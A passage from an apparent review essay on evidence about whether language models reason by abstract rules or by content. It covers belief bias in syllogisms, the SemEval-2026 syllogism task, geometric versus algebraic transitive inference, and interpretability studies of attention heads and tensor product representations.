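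Some of GPT-4o's errors may not have been failures of logic. In one problem, the premise was that you must look after your health, and the expected inference was that you "can choose to" do so. GPT-4o rejected the inference because "can choose to" suggests that you are free not to, which is a reasonable reading of the phrase.

### Directions for validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked inside the models for the source of the bias. They recorded a model's activity just before it gave its verdict on each syllogism, and averaged it separately for the arguments the model called valid and those it called invalid. The difference between the averages gives a direction in the space of possible activity:

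v(validity) = μ(valid) − μ(invalid).

They found a direction for plausibility, their term for believability, in the same way, using a task in which the model saw only the conclusions and judged whether each was true.

To test whether the model used these directions, the researchers added or subtracted them while it worked, a technique known as steering. Steering with each direction could reverse nearly all of the model's judgements on that direction's own task in the late layers of Qwen2.5-32B, but had almost no effect in the early layers.

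The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two main models (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). As controls, Bertolazzi and colleagues compared the validity direction with directions for whether a request is harmless and whether one word names a broader category than another. Those similarities were between −0.17 and 0.13.

In some late layers, steering along the plausibility direction often reversed a model's verdict on whether an argument was valid, and steering along the validity direction often reversed its judgement of whether a statement was true. Across models and prompts, content effects tended to be larger where the two directions were more closely aligned.

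This is causal evidence that the two judgements share some internal processing, but there are reasons to doubt that the alignment fully explains the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues sorted the arguments by the model's own verdicts. If a model already favours believable conclusions, more arguments with such conclusions end up in its "valid" group, so the bias itself could push the validity direction towards plausibility and cause some of the alignment. Some could also come from the similarity between the words "valid" and "true", because the late layers just before an answer may partly represent the word the model is about to write. The control tasks don't rule this out, because their labels aren't near-synonyms of "valid".

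The chain-of-thought results are harder to explain. Writing out steps removed most of the bias but didn't significantly change the alignment between the directions for validity and plausibility. A model can therefore judge arguments well even when these directions are similar, perhaps because the written steps have determined the answer before the point where the researchers measured the alignment.

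Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to separate the two judgements. They subtracted the model's average activity during the plausibility task from its average during the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added the result to the model's activity while it judged syllogisms without a chain of thought. At the layer that worked best, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B.

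In Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The intervention mostly made the model's errors independent of believability rather than less frequent, which suggests that its grasp of logical form was also imperfect. Qwen3-14B's accuracy reportedly rose from 86.5% to 96.7%, but the second figure is identical to its accuracy with a chain of thought, so it may be a copying error.

### A circuit for one kind of syllogism

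Steering shows what can change a verdict, but not how a network gets from the premises to a conclusion. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, traced that process in GPT-2 Medium, a base model with 345 million parameters. They gave it prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and counted the model as successful if it gave C a higher probability than B.

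To find which parts of the model were responsible, the researchers replaced the second B with an unused letter, which broke the link between the premises. They then copied the model's activity on the intact argument into its run on the broken one, one part at a time. If copying a part's activity restored the preference for C, that part had probably helped produce it.

In the early layers, the network tends to repeat the first premise, which would give the wrong answer, B. Several attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, detect that B appears twice. Another head then suppresses B, and further heads carry information about the terms to the end of the prompt, where C becomes the more probable answer. These heads were necessary for the task, and they were sufficient when Kim and colleagues disabled the others by fixing them at their average activity.

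When the arguments used ordinary words instead of letters, the network still needed this circuit, but extra heads that carried knowledge about the world also influenced the answer. Kim and colleagues call this contamination. They found similar suppression in Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. In larger models, more heads contributed in complex ways.

A mechanism that works on arbitrary letters in a base model counts against the strong version of the semantic account, as Yang and colleagues' results did. But the rule is very limited, because a network that only avoided the repeated letter would pass this test. That network would also answer C after "All A are B. Some B are C", even though these premises don't establish any relation between A and C. Kim and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms transfer between types of syllogism but are not general logical operations.

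### SemEval-2026 Task 11

Valentino and Freitas later helped to organise a competition on the same problem at SemEval, an annual series of tests for language software. Teams had to build systems that judge syllogisms by form alone. The training data contained 960 English syllogisms, divided almost equally among the four cells. Many had awkward wording, such as "Not all canines are aquatic creatures known as fish". Other parts added irrelevant premises or used 11 more languages.

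The main score rewards accuracy and penalises the content effect:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) defines both accuracy and the content effect in percentage points. A system with 90% accuracy and a content effect of 10 points scores 90 / (1 + ln 11), or about 26.5. One with 85% accuracy and an effect of 1 point scores 85 / (1 + ln 2), or about 50.2. If the effects were entered as fractions (0.10 and 0.01), the penalty would be small, and the scores would be about 82 and 84.

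SemEval's content effect is also broader than Bertolazzi and colleagues' measure. It averages the gaps in accuracy between believable and unbelievable arguments with the gaps between valid and invalid ones, so a simple preference for one verdict also raises it. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, describe a system whose content effect was about 26 points even though believability changed its accuracy by only about 2 points on average. The system correctly judged nearly all the invalid arguments but only about half of the valid ones.

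Small content effects can easily be due to chance. Kartáč and colleagues calculate that an unbiased system with fractional accuracy a and N arguments per cell would show an average content effect of about 200√(a(1 − a)/(πN)) points. The English test set had only about 48 arguments per cell, so an unbiased system with 98% accuracy would show an effect of about 2.3 points, enough to cut its score to less than half of a perfect score. Based on their simulations, only four of the submissions for this part had a content effect clearly larger than chance would produce.

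Many of the systems used conventional software to judge validity. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used text-matching rules and a language model to identify each argument's form, then checked it against a table of the 24 valid forms. Their system achieved a perfect score. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) also uses a fixed program to judge validity, after rewriting the argument in a standard form. Such results are little evidence of a model's own ability to infer, because the model never has to decide what follows.

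Kartáč and colleagues' comparisons are more informative. They used a small model, Qwen3 4B, to translate each sentence into logical notation, and an automatic theorem prover to judge the result. This system judged 95.8% of the validation arguments correctly, with a content effect of 2.3 points. When the same model judged the formulas itself, accuracy fell to 79.2% and the content effect rose to 20.2 points. So the model could identify the form of most arguments but was much less reliable at working out what followed. The formulas still contained English words such as "computer", so the translation hadn't removed the content.

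Content may also affect how models translate arguments into formal logic. In Akinfaderin and Diallo's system, a prover settled close votes among five model-and-prompt combinations. In 11 cases, the prover's result replaced a correct majority answer, each time because a model had mistranslated a valid argument and the prover rejected it. Eight of those arguments had unbelievable content. In one, the model translated "There are no humans that are not made of glass" as "No humans are made of glass."

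Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used no prover and trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, on syllogisms in which abstract placeholders replaced real things. It reached 96.3% accuracy with a content effect of 2.15 points. This suggests that even a fairly small model can learn to judge syllogisms mostly by form if its training removes the usual connection between form and content. But what it learned, like the textbook list, may apply only to syllogisms.

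### The same bias in people

People also reject valid arguments because they disbelieve the conclusion, and we don't conclude from this that people can't reason. Lampinen and colleagues raise this point against critics who treat any influence of content as a sign that a model isn't really reasoning. They suggest that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree in both people and models.

This is a good reply to those critics, but it doesn't show which account is correct, because the explanation of human reasoning is also disputed. According to an influential theory, people have a fast, intuitive system that produces the bias and a slower, analytical one that can correct it. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a single network can produce both biased and consistent answers, so the human pattern may not require two systems. If people also rely partly on meaning, their bias is no reason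 to think that models use rules.

Similar errors in people and models can have different causes. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may copy the bad inferences people write down, which would fit the memory account. Alternatively, models may learn to favour believable conclusions because most text is believable, which fits the semantic account better. Bertolazzi and colleagues propose a version of this second explanation, in which models rarely see valid arguments with false premises and so learn to associate validity with truth. None of the studies tested these explanations by changing the training data. The errors also differed in the selection task, where people more often chose the two cards that matched the rule, while models more often chose a card that didn't meet the rule's condition.

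The best recent models are much less biased on syllogisms than the people in these experiments, so defending the models no longer requires pointing out that people make mistakes too. But they don't do this well on every formal task. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 99.3% of Poddar and colleagues' arguments correctly, yet it did far worse on Thimmaiah and colleagues' long programs when familiar symbols swapped meanings.

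## Comparing things from memory and from facts in the prompt

A model that is almost perfect on syllogisms but does badly on long programs may infer in more than one way. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe two ways of comparing things and test when people and models use each.

You have probably never compared a windmill with a toaster, yet you know immediately that windmills tend to be larger. But if people are told that Owen is taller than Zoe, Leo is taller than Max, and Max is taller than Owen, most have to work through these facts to conclude that Leo is taller than Zoe. Both conclusions are transitive inferences, in which A > B and B > C together imply A > C. Pigeons, rats and monkeys also make transitive inferences, which suggests that such inferences don't always require explicit logic.

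### The geometric and algebraic strategies

The geometric strategy works only for items whose order is already familiar. With experience, a person or network comes to represent each item by something like a position on a line, with toasters near one end and windmills further along. Comparing two items then takes a single step, checking which is further along the line.

The algebraic strategy compares two items using stated facts, so it needs no earlier knowledge of them and works for any names. It starts at one item and moves from neighbour to neighbour until it finds the other. For example, if Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen, and Owen is taller than Zoe, then Leo is taller than Zoe. If the search reaches the end of the order without finding the second item, that item must be on the other side of the starting item. The search can take many steps.

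It isn't obvious that a network could learn a whole order from comparisons of neighbours alone. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, gives a short proof that a common training method favours it. Suppose a network represents each of N items by a vector and judges their order by each vector's position sᵢ along one direction, where i runs from 0 to N − 1. To get every neighbouring pair right by a margin γ, it needs sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's numbers small, favours the solution with the smallest total of squared vector lengths. Any part of a vector that points away from the line adds length without improving the answers, so the best solution has no such parts. The items end up evenly spaced on the line:

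sᵢ = γ(i − (N − 1)/2).

With seven items and γ = 1, the positions run from −3 to 3, so the first and last items are six units apart even though the network has never compared them. Singh's small transformers developed a line like this, but it broke down as training continued. Weight decay can't be the only cause, because Russin and colleagues found signs of learned orders in networks trained without it.

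### Opposite predictions for seven items

In the order A > B > C > D > E > F > G, the symbolic distance d between two items is the number of neighbouring pairs that link them, so it is 1 for C and D and 6 for A and G. Russin and colleagues predict how accuracy changes with distance by adding a simple source of error to each strategy.

For the geometric strategy, the error is noise in the comparison of positions. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the probability of a correct answer is

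P(correct | d) = Φ(d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large difference in position is more likely to survive the noise.

For the algebraic strategy, the error comes from running out of steps. If a search needs L steps but only K are available, it succeeds when L ≤ K and otherwise ends in a guess:

P(correct | d) = ½ + ½ · P(L ≤ K | d).

The table gives the results of both formulas for σ = 3, with K equally likely to be any number from 1 to 5. It assumes the order has one extra item at each end that does not appear in the questions.

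| Distance | Example | Geometric accuracy | Average algebraic steps | Algebraic accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | C and D | 63% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | C and E | 75% | 2.5 | 85% |
| 4 | B and F | 91% | 3 | 80% |
| 6 | A and G | 98% | 3.5 | 75% |

Comparing neighbours takes no inference steps because one of the stated facts already gives the answer. The exact percentages depend on the assumptions, so Russin and colleagues tested only the predicted directions. Psychologists have found the geometric pattern, called the symbolic distance effect, in people and many other animals. The algebraic strategy predicts a reverse symbolic distance effect, which Russin and colleagues say nobody has yet found in a nonhuman animal.

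### Small networks, people and language models

Russin and colleagues used two kinds of test. Memory tests used items with a familiar order and gave no useful facts. Prompt tests used new items and included comparisons between all neighbouring items, listed in scrambled order.

The researchers first trained ten small transformers from scratch. Pretraining used problems based on 100 different orders and taught the networks to write out the algebraic steps before answering. The researchers then trained them to answer immediately about neighbouring pairs in one fixed order of seven items. On the memory test, accuracy rose with the distance between the two items in the order, although this later training had covered only neighbouring pairs. On the prompt test, accuracy fell with distance, and distant pairs needed more written steps.

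Forty people learned an order of seven pictured objects by guessing which of two some aliens preferred. All 100 training questions compared neighbours in the order. As the distance between two objects in the order increased, people's accuracy also rose on the memory test and fell on the prompt test. On the prompt test, they took about 5 seconds to compare neighbours and about 15 seconds to compare the most distant pair. On the memory test, they took between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds for every pair, and distance had no significant effect on their response time.

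The accuracy result is clearer for the group than for individuals, since only 22 of the 40 people showed both trends. The time result is more consistent, since 39 of them responded more slowly as distance increased on the prompt test.

The tests used 22 open language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For the memory test, the models compared real countries, US states, cities and animals by population, area or weight. For the prompt test, they compared common first names in a random order of height, or invented cities in a random order of population. When the models answered immediately, accuracy rose with distance on the memory test and fell with distance on the prompt test in 15 of 18 models. The 18 exclude four models that had not beaten chance on the memory test.

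Russin and colleagues also cut off the models' reasoning after different numbers of tokens, up to 1,024, and measured how many each model needed to reach 90% of its best accuracy. In 18 of the 19 models for which they could estimate this, the prompt test required more tokens than the memory test, and the number required for the prompt test grew with distance.

The result for comparisons from memory is less surprising than it looks. Countries six ranks apart in the main list differed almost eighteenfold in population, so a rough idea of the figures was enough to make distant comparisons easier. Russin and colleagues also chose the spacing so that one model, Qwen3-32B, would score near chance on neighbours in the list and near 100% at distance six. That model therefore showed the effect by design, and the other models provide more independent evidence. How often text mentions a country may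 also have influenced the answers.

Singh found some evidence of learned orders inside Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model. The digits' positions along one direction in the model had a correlation of about 0.81 with their true order. The correlation for months was only 0.41, perhaps because months form a cycle, which doesn't fit on a line. The directions for digits, months and size words were nearly perpendicular. This suggests that the model learned each order separately, as the semantic account would predict, although Singh didn't test whether the model uses these directions.

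An earlier study, *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023), found that model confidence rose with the distance between the compared items for animal sizes and numbers, but not for months or letters. The cyclical order of months could explain that exception, but not the one for letters, because the alphabet isn't a cycle.

### When the prompt reverses a familiar order

The two strategies give opposite answers if a prompt says that trucks are larger than windmills and toasters are larger than trucks. Russin and colleagues created this kind of conflict in another set of small transformers by putting the items in the same order in 20% of the pretraining problems. When a prompt reversed that order and the networks answered immediately, they mostly followed the familiar order, except when comparing items next to each other in the order. They followed the prompt more often when they wrote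 more steps. Distant pairs again needed more steps, but the networks needed almost no steps when the prompt agreed with the familiar order.

The language models showed a similar conflict, even when prompted to ignore outside knowledge. In 81 of 110 combinations of model and subject, their immediate answers were more accurate when the prompt matched the real order than when it reversed it. With longer reasoning, accuracy on reversed orders rose in 98 of the 110. Immediate answers to reversed prompts also tended to be worse where the model had learned the real order better. Unlike the small transformers, the language models rarely scored far below chance. Prior knowledge seems to have made them less certain more often than it made them confidently wrong.

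Prior knowledge can also get into the written steps. In one case, Qwen2.5-32B was given a prompt that reversed the order of US states by population, and had to decide whether New York ranked above Alabama. It built two correct chains from the prompt, then joined them with "Texas > Kansas", which is true of the real populations but wasn't in the prompt. It reached the wrong answer. This resembles belief bias in syllogisms, where models sometimes write logical-looking arguments for a believable verdict.

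Ninety-nine people had the same difficulty when judging which of two animals was heavier according to a list of statements. When the statements matched the animals' real weights, the median response time was 1.9 seconds and accuracy rose with distance. When the order was shuffled, the median was 10.3 seconds and accuracy fell with distance. On non-neighbouring pairs in the shuffled lists, people were right 83% to 87% of the time when the correct answer matched the real weights, and 56% to 61% of the time when it didn't.

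### Disabling one strategy at a time

Opposite distance effects are evidence of two strategies, but they don't show which mechanisms are behind them. So Russin and colleagues intervened on the small transformers that had learned one especially common order.

To disable the geometric strategy, the researchers found the direction in the networks' activity that encoded this order, then erased each item's position along it at every layer. Accuracy on the memory test fell substantially, and the bias towards the familiar order disappeared on reversed problems. Accuracy after written reasoning hardly changed. When they inverted the positions instead of erasing them, accuracy on the memory test fell below chance, and it fell most for the most distant pairs. Both effects are expected if the networks answer by comparing positions.

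To disable the algebraic strategy, the researchers looked for the attention heads that focused most on the relevant facts while the network wrote its steps. They replaced the output of the top two of 32 heads with its average. Accuracy after reasoning then fell sharply on reversed problems and on the prompt test, but stayed the same on the memory test.

Task difficulty could explain the result of either intervention alone, since damage to a network often hurts whichever task is harder. It is much harder to explain both results this way, because they are opposite.

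The separation was less clear in the transformers from the first experiment. Russin and colleagues disabled heads in those networks during their later training and testing, and found that disabling two random heads affected performance on the prompt test about as much as disabling the two chosen ones. The reasoning in those networks seems to have been spread over more heads.

In Qwen3-32B, erasing the direction that encoded a real-world order lowered accuracy on the memory test but not after reasoning. Disabling 32 of its 4,096 heads had roughly the opposite effect, and random controls changed little. Inverting the direction reversed the small transformers' answers but not Qwen3-32B's. The direction therefore contributes to Qwen3-32B's recall of the order, but the model may also store the order elsewhere.

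### The conditions under which each account could hold

These results suggest that the semantic and rule accounts can both be true of the same model. The semantic account fits best when the items are familiar, their order is stable and the model answers immediately. The rule account fits best when the model can write out its steps and either the items are new or the prompt contradicts what the model knows. Familiarity could also explain why removing the rules barely affected GPT-4 on Tang and colleagues' family-relationship problems in ordinary words, since it had already learned what an aunt is.

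The training data seems to determine which strategies a network acquires. Russin and colleagues pretrained networks on 100 orders of the same items and varied how much more common some orders were than others. When a few orders dominated, the networks did better on the memory test and worse on the prompt test. When all the orders were equally common, the opposite happened. Over a wide range in between, the networks did well on both. Memorising an order is useful if it stays the same, but a network has to work out a changing order from the prompt each time. Ordinary text contains both kinds. For example, windmills are reliably larger than toasters, while one Leo may be taller than Max and another shorter.

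However, putting the facts in the prompt doesn't guarantee an algebraic strategy. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained small transformers on prompts that stated an order and asked only about neighbouring items. The networks learned to find the matching fact and copy its answer, and they failed on distant pairs unless one of the items was at an end of the order. They learned to compare distant pairs when training included questions about them.

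Geerts and colleagues first trained some networks to fit linear equations from examples. These networks could also compare distant pairs. They arranged the new items along a line as they read the prompt, and did better when the items were farther apart. This shows that a network can use a geometric strategy on facts it has only just seen. Language models may be able to do something similar. Six of the seven that Geerts and colleagues tested did better when prompted to imagine the items on a number line than on a circle. The difference was largest when the order stated in the prompt conflicted with what the models had learned in training.

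A more basic problem is that the algebraic strategy fits both the procedure account and the rule account. Russin and colleagues' small transformers learned to reason from many worked examples. In three of the four formats used for those examples, distant pairs needed more steps. In the fourth, where each step stated the relation between the starting item and the item reached so far, distant pairs needed slightly fewer. The language models had no special training for this experiment, but their training text probably contained many similar puzzles. To separate the two accounts, researchers could train a network on the steps for one relation, such as "taller than", and test it on another relation that had no worked examples in its training data.

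### What tests of other inferences would need

Ordering is an unusually convenient kind of inference to study because greater distance makes one strategy easier and the other harder. Even so, the results varied between models. On the prompt test, 7 of the 22 models were at least as accurate at distance six as at distance one when they answered immediately. None of the models had more than 70 billion parameters, and stronger models might be able to follow six links without writing anything.

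Many inferences have no useful equivalent of distance. In a network of friends, for example, a model that had learned who knows whom might represent close friends by similar vectors, and would then connect nearby people more accurately. A model that followed the friendships one at a time would too, so we would learn little about which strategy a model used by testing its accuracy at different distances. Syllogisms can vary in length, but it isn't clear that prior knowledge would make the longer ones easier.

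*ReCogLab* (Liu, Prior and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the tools for such tests. The software generates problems about comparisons, social networks, syllogisms and family records. Researchers can control the number of items, the order of the statements, the amount of irrelevant text and whether the facts agree with real-world knowledge. They can also replace all the examples if a model may have seen them in training.

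Good controls matter as much as the choice of problem. In *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) recommend designing controls to disprove one's own preferred explanation. They describe chimpanzees that picked the picture matching a sample more than 90% of the time. Further controls showed that the chimpanzees had learned 17 separate responses instead of a general matching rule. In another study, pigeons memorised the answers when there were 24 pictures but switched to a rule when there were several hundred. A test for language models should likewise use many relations and names, so that a model can't succeed by memorising a few patterns. Where both strategies predict the same answers, as they might for friendships, researchers would have to use interventions that disable only one of them.

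## Evidence from inside the network: content or abstract structure

Two studies from 2026 intervened on the internal activity of language models and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan conclude that models reason about everyday events largely by matching a problem's content to familiar patterns, which fits the semantic account. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues conclude that models represent information in a form close to that of traditional symbolic systems, which seems to support the rule account. However, the two studies gave models different kinds of problems and measured different outcomes.

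### Everyday causes and effects

Studdiford and Lupyan wrote 433 short problems about everyday events, in 11 categories. In one problem, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader has to say whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. The answer is north, because turning around doesn't move Chicago, and it is still north if the problem uses a painting instead of Chicago. In some problems the reader has to work out an outcome, while in others the reader is given the outcome and has to work out a likely cause.

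The 142 people in the main experiment were right 71% of the time. Among the 46 models, Google's Gemma 4 31B did about as well as people, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers were most like people's, scored only 61%. Its preference for the right answer correlated at 0.89 with people's accuracy across the 22 combinations of category and question type.

Both people and models were sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. On compass directions, people were right 64% of the time about distant places and 58% about nearby objects. Gemma 4 12B also did worse on nearby objects, and its gap was larger. Its average scores corresponded to odds of about 12 to 1 against the right answer for distant places and about 1,500 to 1 against it for nearby objects.

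Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a painting brings to mind an indoor scene, where compass directions seem out of place. If so, people should do better with nearby objects than with distant ones on questions about what is in front or behind. People answered these questions correctly 67% of the time with nearby objects and 75% with distant ones, although the paper's discussion section gives the opposite pattern.

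In another set of problems, only one word changed. If coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, the coffee gets colder, and 79% of people said so. When the problem mentioned stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% said the stew would get colder. Carelessness doesn't explain such errors, because people in a second group often repeated their mistakes when Studdiford and Lupyan had them retry the problems they had got wrong.

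But when almost everyone gives the same answer, they may be reading the problem differently. Someone who mentions a stew and then a stove usually means that the stove heats the stew, so a cooperative reader assumes that it does. A model trained on stories would learn to do the same. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the problems are somewhat ambiguous. The stew result is still a content effect, but it is weak evidence that people or models lack the abstract rule.

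### Heads that respond to content or to structure

To look for the cause of these effects, Studdiford and Lupyan classified the models' attention heads, which they also call "neurons". They wrote six variants of each problem. Three changed the content but not the answer (e.g. replacing the painting with a statue). The other three changed the relation and therefore the answer (e.g. replacing "north" with "south").

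They then took a head's activity on a variant and estimated how the model's answer would change if that activity replaced the head's activity on the original problem. If LD is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, the effect is

Δ = LD(original) − LD(original with the head's activity from the variant).

A head counted as content-sensitive if changing the content had a larger effect than changing the relation, and as structure-sensitive if the reverse was true. Models had both types.

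Disabling just a few of the most content-sensitive heads in Gemma 4 12B made its answers less like people's. Disabling the structure-sensitive heads had less effect than disabling heads chosen at random. The researchers found the same pattern when they combined results from 15 models. The activity of content-sensitive heads was also a better predictor of which problems people would find hard than the activity of structure-sensitive heads. After the researchers controlled for problem type and word frequency, this advantage was at most about 5% of the variation in people's accuracy.

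These tests mainly measured how closely the model's answers matched people's, not how well it reasoned. People were wrong 29% of the time, so a model can become more like them by making the same mistakes. A correlation also doesn't detect changes that affect all problems equally. If structure-sensitive heads helped by the same amount on every problem, disabling them would make the model worse at everything but leave the correlation unchanged.

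Studdiford and Lupyan also repeated the test using the models' preference for the right answer as the outcome. Disabling content-sensitive heads again did more damage than disabling structure-sensitive ones, but the evidence was weaker. The difference was about two standard errors from zero, compared with more than 11 when the outcome was likeness to people.

The strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, were more accurate than people and less like them, because they avoided mistakes that people often made. Studdiford and Lupyan could not inspect the mechanisms of these models, so their evidence about attention heads comes from models that reason less well. Content-sensitive heads might explain why a moderately capable model makes human errors without explaining how the best models avoid them.

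### How a vector can store a structure

McCoy and colleagues instead began by asking how a network that works with lists of numbers can keep track of order. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding the vectors for its three words, "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation, because the order of addition makes no difference. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

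In 1987 Paul Smolensky, one of McCoy's co-authors, proposed a solution called tensor product representations. It divides a structure into fillers, which are its elements, and roles, which are the positions they occupy. In "cats chase dogs", the filler "cats" has the role of subject. Each filler and each role has its own vector. The tensor product multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of numbers. The sum of the grids for all the filler-role pairs represents the whole structure.

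For the list Q, M, Z, the letters could have the vectors Q = (1, 0), M = (0, 1) and Z = (1, 1), and the roles could be first = (1, 0, 0), second = (0, 1, 0) and third = (0, 0, 1). Each grid would then have three columns of two numbers.

| Pair | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q in first place | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| M in second place | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
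| Z in third place | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Sum | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

The sum contains both the letters and their order. Swapping Q and M swaps the first two columns, whereas adding just the three letter vectors gives (2, 2) in either order.

The structure is harder to see when the roles overlap. If second = (1, 1, 0) and third = (0, 1, 1), the columns of the sum become (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1). Neither Q nor M now has a column to itself, but a network can still recover them by subtraction. Column 2 minus column 3 is (0, 1), which is M, and column 1 minus M is (1, 0), which is Q.

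McCoy and colleagues also allow the whole grid to be stretched, rotated and shifted. Their full formula for a network's vector E is

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ and rᵢ are the filler and role vectors, ⊗ is the tensor product, and W and b do the stretching, rotating and shifting. A vector with this structure can look like a random list of numbers.

### Replacing the model's own representations

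McCoy and colleagues use a method called DISCOVER to test whether a network's vectors have this form. They first choose a set of roles, such as positions counted from the left. They then adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's results are as close as possible to the network's vectors. Finally, they replace the network's vectors with the formula's and check whether the network still gives the right answers.

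They began with ten small networks trained to reverse lists of letters. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, the formula worked on at least 99.98% of new lists in every network. It did nearly as well with positions from the right alone but poorly with positions from the left alone, which makes sense because a reversed list starts with the original list's rightmost letter. The formula also did poorly when every letter had the same role, and so recorded which letters were present but not their order.

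They then studied seven open language models, using the vector for the full stop at the end of a list or sentence. When they replaced this vector with one computed from the formula, a separate network could still recover the words with little or no loss. But they had trained that network to recover the words, so the test didn't show whether the language models themselves use the structure.

For a stronger test, they chose GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and six tasks.

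| Domain | Task | GPT-OSS's own accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | Calculate expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3 | Above 96% |
| Logic | Pick the first of four conclusions that follows from two premises | 76% |
| Code | Predict the output of a short Python program | Above 96% |
| Language | Turn an active sentence into a passive one | 94% |
| Language | Change a sentence from past to present tense | Above 96% |
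| Language | Turn a statement into a question | Above 96% |

The formula's output replaced the model's vectors for each problem's tokens at all 25 layers. Average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on every task, and the gap was largest in arithmetic.

This required detailed roles. In the version that worked best, each token's vector contained that token and all earlier ones, each with a task-specific role such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter in list x". The researchers wrote a program to assign these roles.

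The formula replaced the model's representation of the problem, but the model still had to compute the answer. McCoy and colleagues leave open how GPT-OSS builds these vectors and how it processes them, which limits the support for the rule account. On the syllogisms, the formula could stand in for the model's representation of the premises, yet GPT-OSS still gave the wrong conclusion 24% of the time. A model can represent the premises perfectly and then give a conclusion because it sounds plausible.

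### Editing one part of a structure

If the formula is right, researchers should be able to replace one element of a problem without changing the rest. To turn Q, M, Z into Q, M, U, they would subtract the vector for "Z in third place" and add the vector for "U in third place".

McCoy and colleagues made 31 types of edits to GPT-OSS, and the model gave the answer for the edited problem 90.3% of the time on average. For example, when they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, the model's answer should have changed from −14 to −34. Edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time.

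Other edits kept the filler but changed its role. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers moved "polite" from the object to the subject, and the model responded as if the economists were polite. This worked 98% of the time with adjectives, 96% with relative clauses and 89% with prepositional phrases. In a further test, edits often succeeded when they followed the sentence's grammar, but not when they followed only its word order.

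When the researchers edited only the vector of the word they were changing, replacing a filler usually still worked, but changing a role worked much less well. A word's identity therefore seems to be stored largely in its own vector, while information about structure is spread over the vectors of many words.

A network could also pass many of these tests by storing "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated items. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without certain pairs, then tested it on those pairs. If the pairs were unrelated, the formula could only guess the order of the unfamiliar items. Since n items have n! possible orders, a guess for three items would be right one time in six. The formula did substantially better than chance on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic.

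The missing pairs probably appeared many times in GPT-OSS's own training data, so the result shows that its representations have reusable parts, but not that it can handle new combinations. McCoy and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that networks may develop this kind of structure only for the combinations in their training data, which would be an important difference from a general rule.

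### Three kinds of attention head

Yang and colleagues studied the steps a model takes from a problem to an answer, which are part of what DISCOVER leaves out. They found three kinds of attention head at work when Llama3-70B completed ABA and ABB patterns. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the tokens within each example and mark the last one as A or B. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, look back at the ends of the examples and predict whether A or B comes next. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, then find the token that the predicted letter stands for in the unfinished example.

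Their main test used pairs of prompts that had the same correct answer for different reasons. A simplified example is "lamp fig lamp, stone river" and "fig lamp lamp, river stone". The first follows ABA and the second ABB, but "stone" comes next in both. The researchers copied a head's activity from the second prompt into the first. The answer to the first prompt should stay "stone" if the head carried that token, but switch to "river" if it carried the variable B. Copying the activity of symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads pushed the model towards "river".

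To find the retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues used two prompts that had the same pattern but ordered the tokens of the unfinished example differently. Copying a retrieval head's activity from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the first prompt's answer, as expected if these heads carry the answer itself.

Disabling the most important heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers disabled the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to have the same effect. The symbolic induction heads were mostly different from standard induction heads, which continue a sequence by finding an earlier copy of the same token. The symbolic induction heads largely overlapped with heads that other researchers had found to carry a summary of the prompt's task.

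These tests used small sets of prompts about two very simple rules. In the version published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yang and colleagues extended the work to 13 open models and added analogies between letter strings and between words. They found robust evidence of the three stages in three of the four model families and less clear evidence in GPT-2, the oldest family.

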